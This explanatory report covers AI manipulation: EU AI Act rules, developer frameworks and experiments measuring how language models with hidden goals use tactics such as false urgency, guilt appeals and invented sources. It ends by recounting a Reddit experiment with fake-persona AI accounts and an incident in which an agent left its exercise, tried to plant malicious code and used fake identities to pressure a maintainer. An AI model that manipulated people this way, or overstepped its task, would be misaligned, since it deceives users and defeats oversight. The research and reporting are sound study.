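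Authorities also don't have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed. They ask whether the technique is likely to impair the decision of an average member of the group it affects. This standard works badly when a system tailors its message to one person, so authorities may then consider that person instead. In the Commission's view, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Few users of any chatbot know how it might affect their behaviour.

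### The effect of requiring significant harm

Whether the ban applies depends heavily on the harm, as two of the European Commission's examples show. In one, a company's well-being chatbot, meant to help people live healthily, exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if it is foreseeable that some users will follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, even though the company meant well.

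In the other example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. They feel some stress and discomfort, but the Commission considers these temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. The ban doesn't apply because significant harm is unlikely. The Commission adds that the chatbot hides nothing beyond the promotion of healthy habits. Susser and colleagues would object that subliminal promotion is itself hidden, and that smokers who quit this way don't know why they did.

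Article 5(1)(a) thus covers only the bottom right-hand corner of the table at the start of this section, where manipulation leads to harm, and only if the manipulation causes serious harm or probably will. Akbulut and colleagues remark that the EU defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Outcomes do decide most cases, but the ban also has conditions about the process. The article doesn't ban honest advice that leads to an eating disorder, because the adviser used no manipulative or deceptive technique.

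The Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and looks at how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be undone, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Serious injury qualifies, but bruises usually don't. Small psychological effects may add up to significant harm over time. A companion app that is merely designed to be appealing is outside the ban, but one that makes its users emotionally dependent and contributes to suicidal behaviour could fall within it.

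The shopping assistant's false deadline would almost certainly fall outside the rule. If a million customers believe it and each overpays by $10 a month, together they lose $120 million a year, but each loses only $120. The Commission treats the number of victims as relevant, but it also requires the effect on individuals to be significant in each case. Akbulut and colleagues, by contrast, study minor harms partly because small losses to individuals may add up to a large one for society.

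Other laws make the threshold of significant harm easier to defend. EU consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices that are likely to affect an average consumer's decision to buy, even if they cause no significant harm. It would probably cover the false deadline and possibly the selective list. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using *dark patterns*, designs that mislead users or push them into things they may not want. A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly. Imposing such fines for every advertising trick would require a much more precise definition of manipulation than anyone has produced.

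This defence works for shopping but less well for politics. If a chatbot tricks a voter into supporting the wrong candidate, the voter hasn't suffered an obvious physical, psychological or financial harm. The Commission mentions harm to society, but mainly as something that can add to harm to individuals. Separate EU rules on political advertising require labels and restrict targeting, but a chatbot that voters consult for advice doesn't look much like an advertisement.

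### What the Commission counts as persuasion

The Act doesn't ban lawful persuasion, so the European Commission has to say how persuasion differs from manipulation. The Commission's sense of "persuasion" is close to rational persuasion but allows appeals to emotion. A persuasive system gives accurate information, is open about its objectives and how it works, and leaves people free to decide. The shopping assistant's honest cost comparison falls short of this standard if the assistant hides that it earns a commission. The comparison still wouldn't be a banned practice, because falling short of the standard isn't enough to meet all the conditions of the ban.

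The Commission adds that persuasion tends to benefit both sides, whereas manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This generalisation fits some cases badly. A lawyer who persuades a jury with excellent arguments may do the other side no good, and the friends who secretly placed articles about calories wanted to help.

Consent can also make subliminal techniques acceptable. One of the Commission's examples is an app that uses them to teach foreign languages. The Commission doesn't consider this manipulation, because users are told about the techniques and agree to them. Doctors may also use AI-based subliminal techniques in treatment if the patient or a legal representative explicitly consents and the doctors follow medical standards. The language app is therefore lawful because its users consent, unlike the stop-smoking chatbot, which is lawful because its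 result is good.

### Children, older people and people in debt

Point (b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. It doesn't list techniques, so a system can break the rule openly and without lying.

One of the European Commission's examples is a toy that rewards children with praise and digital prizes for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another is an algorithm that shows advertisements for predatory loans to people in poor neighbourhoods. A borrower might read the terms, understand exactly what the lender is doing and still sign out of desperation. That is closer to exploitation, like the sale of the anchor in Locke's example, and Susser and colleagues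 wouldn't call it manipulation.

Point (b) also doesn't require the system to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that the people this point protects are already less able to make such decisions or to defend themselves. That explanation is reasonable for small children but less convincing for people in debt, because many of them understand their choices well and have no good ones.

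Only some circumstances put people in a protected group. Extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority count as specific situations, and temporary unemployment or heavy debt may. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can be lonely. A companion app that exploits loneliness would therefore fall under the ban only if it met the stricter conditions of point (a). Owning a particular model of phone doesn't count either, even though it may indicate something about a person's income.

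Both points still applied in December 2026. A regulation of July 2026 added two other bans to Article 5. These bans took effect on 2 December (*Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, a 2026 summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados).

### A code for the most powerful models

Article 5 covers particular systems and what they do to people. The EU also has rules for the large models those systems are built on. In 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to comply with these rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of one part of the code, covers the most advanced models. Its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

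According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The code describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

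The code differs from Article 5 in several ways. Changing beliefs is enough, even if nobody has acted on them yet. The code mentions democratic processes, so it covers the political cases that fit Article 5 poorly. The influence doesn't have to be covert, but the risk is greater in long conversations and where people can't reasonably detect the influence. The harm may be spread over a population instead of falling heavily on one person.

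The code also departs from the usual vocabulary by treating persuasion as one of the means of manipulation. Jones and Bergen, for example, treat manipulation as a kind of persuasion. Read literally, the code might class a model that changed millions of minds with honest arguments as presenting a risk of harmful manipulation. The word "distortion" presumably excludes this case, but it leaves open what an undistorted opinion would be. Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions are meant to solve that problem.

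Companies that follow the code have to identify how the risk could arise, test their models (usually with help from outside evaluators), and reduce any unacceptable risk. They are still working out how to do this. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a task force of companies that signed the code has discussed how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation.

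### Google DeepMind's threshold

Developers also set rules for themselves. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) defines levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm. The company added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025 and still calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it could systematically and substantially change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably result in severe harm beyond what would occur in a world without generative AI.

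If a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind must develop safeguards and make a documented case that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing it to the public. In judging the risk, the company may consider whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with weaker protections. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, reasoning that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, calls it an improvement but criticizes the company for relying on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

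The framework treats manipulation as *misuse*, meaning that someone with bad intentions uses the model to cause harm. A propagandist who uses a chatbot to manipulate voters fits this description, but a shop whose assistant has learned to invent deadlines doesn't. The shop never asked for the false deadlines, and selling a few overpriced phone plans is far from severe harm. The framework isn't meant to cover every risk, and Google has other policies for ordinary ones. But the focus on misuse also leaves out a more serious version of the shop's problem, in which a widely used model manipulates people on a large scale because its training rewarded manipulation.

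The four texts use the traditional tests for manipulation and deception very selectively:

| Text | Intention | Covertness | False belief | Exploited weakness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No, a distorting effect is enough | Only for subliminal techniques | Only for deceptive techniques, which include misleading truths | Typical of manipulative techniques | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely |
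| AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | No, a distorting effect is enough | No | No | Yes, due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | Significant harm to someone, actual or reasonably likely |
| EU code of practice | "Strategic" suggests a purpose | Makes the risk greater | Deception is one of three means | Mentioned as one possible consequence | Threat to large populations or through powerful decision-makers |
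| Google DeepMind's framework | Assumes that a person misuses the model | Not part of the threshold | Not part of the threshold | Not part of the threshold | Severe harm |

Every row requires harm or a risk of it, and none makes covertness a general requirement. Susser and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that manipulation must be covert but needn't have any bad result beyond the loss of autonomy. The texts in the table are meant to pick out cases serious enough for a fine or a delayed release, so it makes sense that they focus on harm. Influence can stay below these thresholds and still be unacceptable.

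### OpenAI's values

Rules of this kind specify when companies should act, but models also require guidance for ordinary conversations. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all refer to manipulation or related ideas in their public documents. OpenAI's main document of this kind, the Model Spec, describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version on 29 October 2026.

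OpenAI built the new version of its Model Spec around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is unsure of. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Minimizing harm is about outcomes, but a model can violate the values of honesty and agency without harming anyone, because they are largely about how a model influences people.

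In an earlier version, according to a copy on the Chinese developer site CSDN, OpenAI explicitly promised not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. That promise, much like Google DeepMind's threshold, concerned what people do with the models, whereas the values concern how the models behave.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

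The shopping assistant is a difficult case. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models direct them, within limits OpenAI sets. Suppose a phone shop tells its assistant to recommend only plans that earn a commission, and the shop's cheapest plan earns none. Shops are normally free to choose what they promote, and the assistant can truthfully answer questions about the promoted plans. But a customer who asks for the cheapest plan needs to hear about the one the shop wants left out. The assistant could follow the instruction without giving the customer a false belief if it named the cheapest promoted plan and said it had been asked to cover only some of the shop's plans. Presenting its list as complete would be dishonest, even though the customer's loss is far too small for the AI Act's ban on manipulation to apply.

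## Can manipulation be measured apart from persuasion?

Regulators and developers can enforce rules against manipulation only if they can tell when a model is manipulating someone. Persuasion in the broad sense is fairly easy to measure, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation and compare the answers. But the answers can change in the same way whether someone heard a good argument or fell for a trick. The transcript shows which tactics the model tried, but not whether they worked. Since 2025, several teams have tried to overcome these limits with experiments based on different ideas of what manipulation is.

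### Google DeepMind's experiment

Akbulut and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each participant dealt with a question about public policy, finance or health. They rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the question and then rated it again. The researchers randomly varied how they learned about it:

- The *tactics group* talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against police use of facial recognition, and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics.
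- The *hidden-goal group* talked to the same model with the same kind of goal, but nobody told it to use manipulative tactics. Its instructions also forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.
- The *card group* had no conversation. They turned over cards with short arguments or reviews, which also favoured one side.

A view counted as strengthened if it moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. It counted as reversed if it crossed the midpoint to the side the model or the cards favoured.

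People's slider ratings sometimes mean little, so the researchers also measured what participants did. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaign group. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see an adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their plan. In the health experiments, they compared two food supplements and could ask for a consultation or give up part of their bonus for a trial pack. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were invented, and the researchers debriefed everyone at the end.

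### Counting eight tactics

To measure what the model did, Akbulut and colleagues took eight tactics from the longer list that El-Sayed and colleagues had published in 2024:

- appealing to guilt;
- exaggerating dangers or making them up;
- blaming or running down an outside group;
- sowing doubt about other people or institutions, such as the news media;
- making people doubt their own perception or memory;
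- making promises that the model can't keep;
- pressing people to conform;
- creating false urgency or scarcity.

None of the eight has to be hidden, so the shopping assistant's open appeal to guilt would count, as would its false claim that the old phone plan is ending. Leaving the cheapest plan off its list would not count, because selective use of facts isn't one of the eight. The assistant's silence about its commission wouldn't count either.

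A language model acted as judge, marking which tactics appeared in each reply. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, it was right about 95% of the time. It agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time on a harder set, which was made up of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged and included no obvious negatives.

Experts then labelled a small number of the hard cases. Their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and their agreement with the lay raters was slightly below zero. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge identifies the tactics more consistently than lay raters do. A simpler reading is that nobody agrees much about borderline cases, so the measured share of replies that contain a tactic depends a good deal on who labels them.

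The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies in the tactics group and 8.8% in the hidden-goal group. Appeals to fear, attacks on outsiders and appeals to guilt were the most common. Each participant read at least five replies. If the tactics were scattered at random across replies, about 84% of five-reply conversations in the tactics group would contain at least one, compared with about 37% in the hidden-goal group.

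An 8.8% rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model uses these tactics when it has no goal. That figure can't come from the card group, but simulated conversations, in which another model played the participant, give some idea. The judge found the tactics in 1.9% of Gemini's replies when it was only helping the participant decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. So giving a model a side to argue for seems to cause some manipulation without anyone asking for it, even if the exact rates don't carry over to real people.

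### What changed people's minds

The study reports its effects as *odds ratios*, which compare each chat group with the card group. For example, among people who began on the other side of a policy question, 232 changed sides after talking to the model that had only a hidden goal and 276 didn't, so the odds of changing sides were 0.84. In the card group, 174 changed sides and 379 didn't, so the odds were 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the chat worked no better than the cards.

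| Outcome | Policy, tactics | Policy, hidden goal | Finance, tactics | Finance, hidden goal | Health, tactics | Health, hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View strengthened | 1.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.53 | (1.04) | 0.73 |
| View reversed | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.42 | (0.79) |
| Agreed to act | 1.34 | 1.25 | (1.20) | (1.16) | (1.07) | (1.05) |
| Gave up or staked money | (1.25) | (1.25) | 1.52 | 1.38 | (1.16) | (1.02) |

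Brackets mark results compatible with no effect. The chatbot clearly beat the cards in finance, and by a smaller margin in policy. Its effects on money were smaller than its effects on opinion. In finance, 62% of the tactics group and 60% of the hidden-goal group staked their bonus, compared with 52% of the card group.

The health results look odd because people who talked to the model when it had only a hidden goal were less likely to strengthen their preference than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made the model stick closely to the information it had been given. Participants did find the model less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects.

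The cards were also unusually effective. They strengthened the preferences of 58% of the people who could have moved that way in the health experiments, but only 17% in finance. The hidden-goal chatbot managed 50% in health and 42% in finance. By this measure, then, it was no weaker on health than on finance, but it was up against much better cards. (It did reverse more people's views in finance.)

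The health cards, meant as a neutral baseline for measuring the AI's influence, were written as reviews by members of a focus group. One reviewer reported falling asleep within 15 minutes of taking a sleeping tablet. Both the reviewers and the tablets were fictitious. Vivid personal stories are a classic way to exploit people's tendency to overrate evidence that comes easily to mind, so the cards arguably manipulated people more than the chatbot did.

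Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For instance, they were more willing to act on health and policy questions, although fewer of them had strengthened their views. A developer that tests a model only on Americans could easily misjudge its effects elsewhere.

### More tactics, but not more success

In the policy experiments, the share of replies that contained a manipulative tactic more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but the instructions made no detectable difference to any of the four outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't consistently predict how well it changes minds, and that developers have to measure both.

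The evidence for this sensible conclusion is thinner than the size of the study suggests. Instructing the model to manipulate did lead more people to strengthen their views in finance, and to strengthen or reverse them in health. Nobody knows how often the model used the tactics in those conversations, because the researchers had validated the judge only on policy and didn't apply it elsewhere. The two chat groups also differed in more than the tactics, since only the hidden-goal model was told not to deceive.

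Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt ended in a change of mind less often, while those in which it attacked outsiders or cast doubt on other sources did so more often. These figures are corrected, because the original version contained a data-filtering error. Perhaps people dislike being made to feel guilty and become more resistant. But the model chose when to use each tactic, and it may have used guilt mainly with people who were already refusing to change their minds. To settle this, researchers would have to assign the tactics at random. They would also have to adjust for the number of comparisons, which this exploratory analysis didn't do.

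### Both chatbots had something to hide

Susser and colleagues hold that influence is manipulative when it is hidden. Both of Google DeepMind's chatbots hid that they were working towards a particular answer, and many people seem not to have noticed. Participants in the policy experiments rated whether the chatbot had given them "a balanced and objective perspective", and the average was 3.7 out of 5 in the hidden-goal group and 3.5 in the tactics group. The ratings varied widely, so some participants probably did notice. In Susser and colleagues' terms, those people were targets of attempted manipulation.

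Both chat groups may therefore have been manipulated, whatever the judge found in the replies. The hidden aim is enough for manipulation under the definition in the longer of Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's two papers. Under the shorter paper's definition, the model would also have to exploit some weakness, which an accurate argument about school taxes might not do. The cards may also have been manipulative, because the researchers presented the policy arguments as a summary of top search results when they had picked them to favour one side.

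If so, the finding that tactics added little in the policy experiments isn't a finding that manipulation adds little to persuasion. It compares one kind of covert influence with another. Separating the effect of hiding from the effect of the tactics would take four groups:

| | Without manipulative tactics | With manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Goal disclosed | An open advocate | An open advocate who plays on guilt and fear |
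| Goal hidden | The hidden-goal group | The tactics group |

Akbulut and colleagues filled only the bottom row, so "persuasive efficacy" is the right term for their outcome. Salvi and colleagues came closer to comparing open and hidden goals in their bookshop experiment. They found little evidence that hiding the goal makes a chatbot more persuasive, though hiding it may still wrong the people the chatbot is talking to.

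A change of mind also doesn't show that anyone was harmed. Akbulut and colleagues use belief and behaviour change as a stand-in for outcome harm, partly because actually harming participants would be unethical. But reasonable people disagree about facial recognition, so changing someone's view of it isn't necessarily harmful, and some investors are right to take more risk. Other researchers have addressed this problem by using questions that have a right answer.

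### Truthful and deceptive persuasion in a quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz for money. Some took it alone, while others chatted about each question with either a human who earned a bonus for persuading them or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly told the partner to argue for the right answer, which they call *truthful* persuasion, or the wrong one, which they call *deceptive*.

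| Partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right one | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by 15 when it argued for incorrect ones, a larger effect than paid human persuaders had in either case. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by about 8 points and lowered it by about 17. Its effect was larger than that of the original study's human persuaders only when it argued for incorrect answers.

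This design measures harm much better than a question about school taxes can. It also comes close to Tarsney's test, because we can look up which singer recorded "I Dreamed a Dream" and don't have to work out what people would believe after weeks of reading. But a third of the questions in the bank were forecasts, such as whether it would rain in Phoenix on a certain day. For those, Claude had to treat the outcome it considered more likely as correct, so "truthful" meant something different.

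More importantly, the labels depend on whether a partner argued for the correct answer, regardless of the methods it used. A partner could invent a source for a correct answer and still count as truthful, or mislead people toward a wrong answer using only facts. Claude had the same instructions in both cases. It was allowed to lie, and if anyone asked, it was to say that it was steering them to the correct answer. By Jones and Bergen's definition, a conversation in which Claude argued for the wrong answer contains deception if the quiz taker ended up believing that answer and the influence was covert and exploited a weakness. Conversations in which it argued for the correct answer may also contain deception, if Claude supported that answer with a made-up fact.

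The quiz takers were also warned that their partner might be an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", so this influence was less hidden than Google DeepMind's. Some of them used the warning. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers didn't fall significantly. Human partners saw no such decline. People who had stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer while Claude argued against it were also less inclined to follow Claude's advice afterwards.

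Liu and colleagues looked for message features that could explain Claude's advantage. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, but the best predictor was how often a message used words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" or "completely". The analysis was exploratory, and these words may simply accompany other features of Claude's writing. None of Google DeepMind's eight tactics covers unjustified confidence, although it can mislead as effectively as a false deadline. Shi and colleagues' scheme does cover it, as a fabrication about the model's own certainty.

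### A neutral agent and two with hidden incentives

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation mainly as covert influence towards hidden objectives, which is close to Susser and colleagues' definition. The 233 participants faced imaginary decisions about purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the emotional scenarios, the good option was to deal actively with the problem, and the harmful ones included self-blame.

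Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again. One agent tried to help, a second had a hidden incentive to promote one of the harmful options, and a third had the same incentive plus a set of manipulation strategies from the psychological literature. People whose agent had only the hidden incentive had 5.2 times the odds of rating the promoted option above the best one in the financial scenarios, and 5.5 times in the emotional ones, compared with people who had the helpful agent. When the agent also had the strategies, the odds were 8.0 and 5.7 times as high. Sabour and colleagues found no clear evidence that the strategies made the agent more effective overall, which fits the results of Google DeepMind's policy experiments.

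The strategies may even have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 29% of participants who met the agent with strategies mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their comments without being asked about one, compared with 13% of those whose agent had only the hidden incentive and none of those with the helpful agent. Most people still found the manipulative agents helpful.

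The odds ratios look much larger than Google DeepMind's, but part of the difference comes from using people who talked to a helpful agent as the comparison group. According to an earlier version of the paper, people in the emotional scenarios switched to the best option in 28% of cases after talking to the helpful agent and in about 12% after talking to the other agents. The gap between the groups therefore includes the effect of missing good advice as well as the effect of following bad advice. Someone who would have chosen badly without any advice, and still did after talking to the manipulative agent, adds to the apparent effect.

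The trial also had no agent that openly promoted the harmful option, so it can't show how much of the effect came from hiding the promotion. And it is easier to accept bad advice about an imaginary purchase than about your own money. Sabour and colleagues call the results preliminary.

### Hidden goals that are good for people

All of these hidden agendas were either harmful or debatable. *The Hidden Puppet Master* adds some that are meant to help. Its taxonomy, PUPPET, draws on the idea from Susser and colleagues and from Noggle that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses, and separately classifies the hidden goal as good or bad. A chatbot that secretly encourages a lonely user to see friends would be manipulative but prosocial, like the friends who planted articles about the calories in alcohol.

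In the experiment, 1,035 participants in the US and the UK asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as investing or loneliness. The model had a harmful hidden goal, a prosocial one or none. Under each of these conditions, it adapted its replies to what participants had said about themselves in some chats but not others. When it had a hidden goal, it could also choose from a changing list of manipulative tactics. Participants rated a related statement before and after the chat, such as that overworking can improve people's lives.

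Ratings moved by an average of almost 16 points out of 100, in either direction. People whose model had a harmful hidden goal had twice the odds of shifting towards the harmful belief. So the goal's direction mattered, but the experiment can't show whether hiding it did, because every model with a hidden goal also had the tactics and the neutral models had neither. PUPPET is therefore better at separating manipulation from harm in theory than at separating manipulation from persuasion in its experiment.

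The study's most useful result for testers is that automatic detectors' ratings had almost no relationship to how far people's beliefs moved. The ratings came from prompts, taken from four earlier projects, that score conversations for manipulation, lying or unethical persuasion. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, nearly all the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The exception was a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, which had a weak correlation of 0.14.

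This supports Akbulut and colleagues' view that tactics and effects need separate tests, but the measure ignored the direction of change. A participant who moved 20 points away from the model's advice counted as just as strongly affected as one who moved 20 points towards it. A detector could be good at spotting the tactics that win people over and still score badly on this measure if those same tactics drive others away.

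Four language models then read each conversation and predicted the participant's final rating. The correlations with the actual shift were much higher, from 0.38 to 0.46, but the predictions were still poor in practical terms. The best model missed the final rating by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for guessing "no change" every time.

Two trained human raters judged a small sample of the same transcripts. They agreed well about how far the model was pursuing a hidden goal (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), less well about how manipulative it was (0.61), and had the most trouble agreeing on which tactic it was using (0.47). The two higher figures come from only 17 conversations, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that testers who know a system's instructions may find it easier to check for a hidden goal than to count tactics.

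### When the target is also a model

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many benchmarks replace the person with a language model. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models advise a simulated user in 1,000 scenarios, for a total of 13,000 conversations. GPT-4o played the user, with assigned weaknesses, and also judged the conversations. It read the adviser's written reasoning as well as its replies, and scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies.

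Yue and colleagues define manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with rational deliberation. They count fabrication and fake authority as manipulative strategies, so they treat deception as part of manipulation, as Susser and colleagues do. They also count flattery, emotional blackmail and fostering dependence. Four models had average total scores above 30 out of 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. These were also among the most capable models in the test. GPT-5.4 was just as capable but scored lower, so more capable models aren't necessarily more manipulative.

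In this benchmark, the more manipulative the conversations were, the less the simulated user resisted, with a correlation of −0.89. This does not necessarily contradict the studies with people, because the correlation was calculated from 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario. Averaging over 200 conversations removes the differences between individuals, which made people so hard to predict in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. GPT-4o probably also rated the user's resistance. If so, it may have been more likely to rate the user as giving in after it had rated a conversation as highly manipulative.

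The simulated user may also have been too compliant. Of all the strategies in the benchmark, emotional blackmail was most closely linked to lost resistance. But Akbulut and colleagues found that, with real people, appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion. A model playing an anxious person may give in to pressure because anxious characters in stories do, whereas a real anxious person can get annoyed and close the window. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users may lack people's irrationality and complicated ways of resisting. A developer that relied on the benchmark alone might focus on removing emotional blackmail and overlook strategies that work better on its customers.

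The scores themselves are also open to some doubt. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and dependence fell, but its scores for obfuscation, tactical deception and deliberately holding back rose. Yue and colleagues think the model may only have been wording its answers more cautiously. If they are right, the judge scored cautious wording as manipulation, and a shopping assistant that started to mention exceptions and uncertainties could be rated more manipulative than before.

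## How do the accounts sort difficult cases?

A single score for manipulation mixes several questions that are easier to answer separately. The accounts so far suggest five, and it helps to take them roughly in order of how much a tester has to find out:

1. Does the influence remove options, or threaten to? If it leaves no reasonable choice, it is coercion.
2. Does it work by causing a false belief? If so, it is deception, although some accounts also require intent.
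3. Is it hidden from the target? Susser and colleagues and Jones and Bergen call it manipulation only if it is.
4. Does it exploit a weakness in how the target decides? For El-Sayed and colleagues, even open influence can then be manipulation.
5. Would the target endorse the result when fully informed? Tarsney's test depends on this.

The other questions still need answers after one gets a yes, because a case can involve more than one kind of influence. A manager who waves a fake gun, for example, both threatens and deceives the staff. If the target saw through the attempt, the answers describe what the influencer tried to do. The list leaves out intention because testers often can't establish it. They can sort the case first and then ask who, if anyone, meant the influence to work that way.

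Each of the shopping assistant's doubtful messages had one main problem. Real cases usually have several.

### Sound arguments from people who don't exist

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran more than 30 AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's rules forbid undisclosed automation. For each post, the system wrote sixteen possible replies, and a language model chose which one to publish. Some replies drew on guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other models made from the poster's earlier posts. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

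Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to label the tactics in the 1,532 comments that the moderators released. In 42.9% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma. In 64.7%, it claimed to speak from personal experience, though it cited formal credentials in only 3.9%. The labelling model marked 46.1% of the comments as targeting someone's identity, but this figure probably overstates how personal the targeting was. One comment counted because it mentioned teenagers, whether or not the reader was a teenager.

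Two of the comments show why the false identity matters more in some cases than others. In one, the writer argued that the United States could have extensive public transport, because China and Russia run excellent railways across huge territories. Readers can check this argument without knowing who wrote it. In the other, the writer claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts, which is evidence only if somebody met them.

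Neither comment threatened anyone, and both left readers with the false belief that a person was writing. But the railway argument doesn't depend on that belief. It could even be rational persuasion by Jones and Bergen's standard, which requires a transparent argument. The comment about construction workers is deception, because it works by making readers believe in experiences that nobody had.

Susser and colleagues would call both comments manipulation, since the researchers deliberately hid what was going on. Their test of ordinary assumptions gives a clear answer here because the forum's rules entitled members to assume that they were arguing with people, though it may not give one elsewhere on the internet. By Tarsney's test, the railway comment misleads readers about who is talking to them, but it misleads them about public transport only if it moves them away from what they would think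 if they had all the facts.

The question about weaknesses is harder to answer. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, 43.8% of the comments used vivid cases as evidence of how common something was, and 24.4% suppressed or dismissed evidence against their position. People also do both when they argue. Jaidka and Ahmed compare the AI comments with figures for human comments from other studies, and say that a comparison within the same threads is still needed. They also didn't label whether an argument was sound. Users credited the accounts with changing some minds, but nobody knows how often this was due to the argument rather than the invented author.

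Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that disclosure rules are not enough, and that auditors should examine how AI systems make themselves credible. That may be true in general, but disclosure would have helped a good deal in this case. An "AI" label on each account would have shown that all the life stories were invented, without weakening the railway argument.

### An agent that made up its supporters

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what AI models can do, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a public software project run by people unconnected to it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how the model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press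 one maintainer to approve the code. The Record reports that after a user publicly identified the code as malicious, the model timed further fake endorsements to look like independent feedback. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

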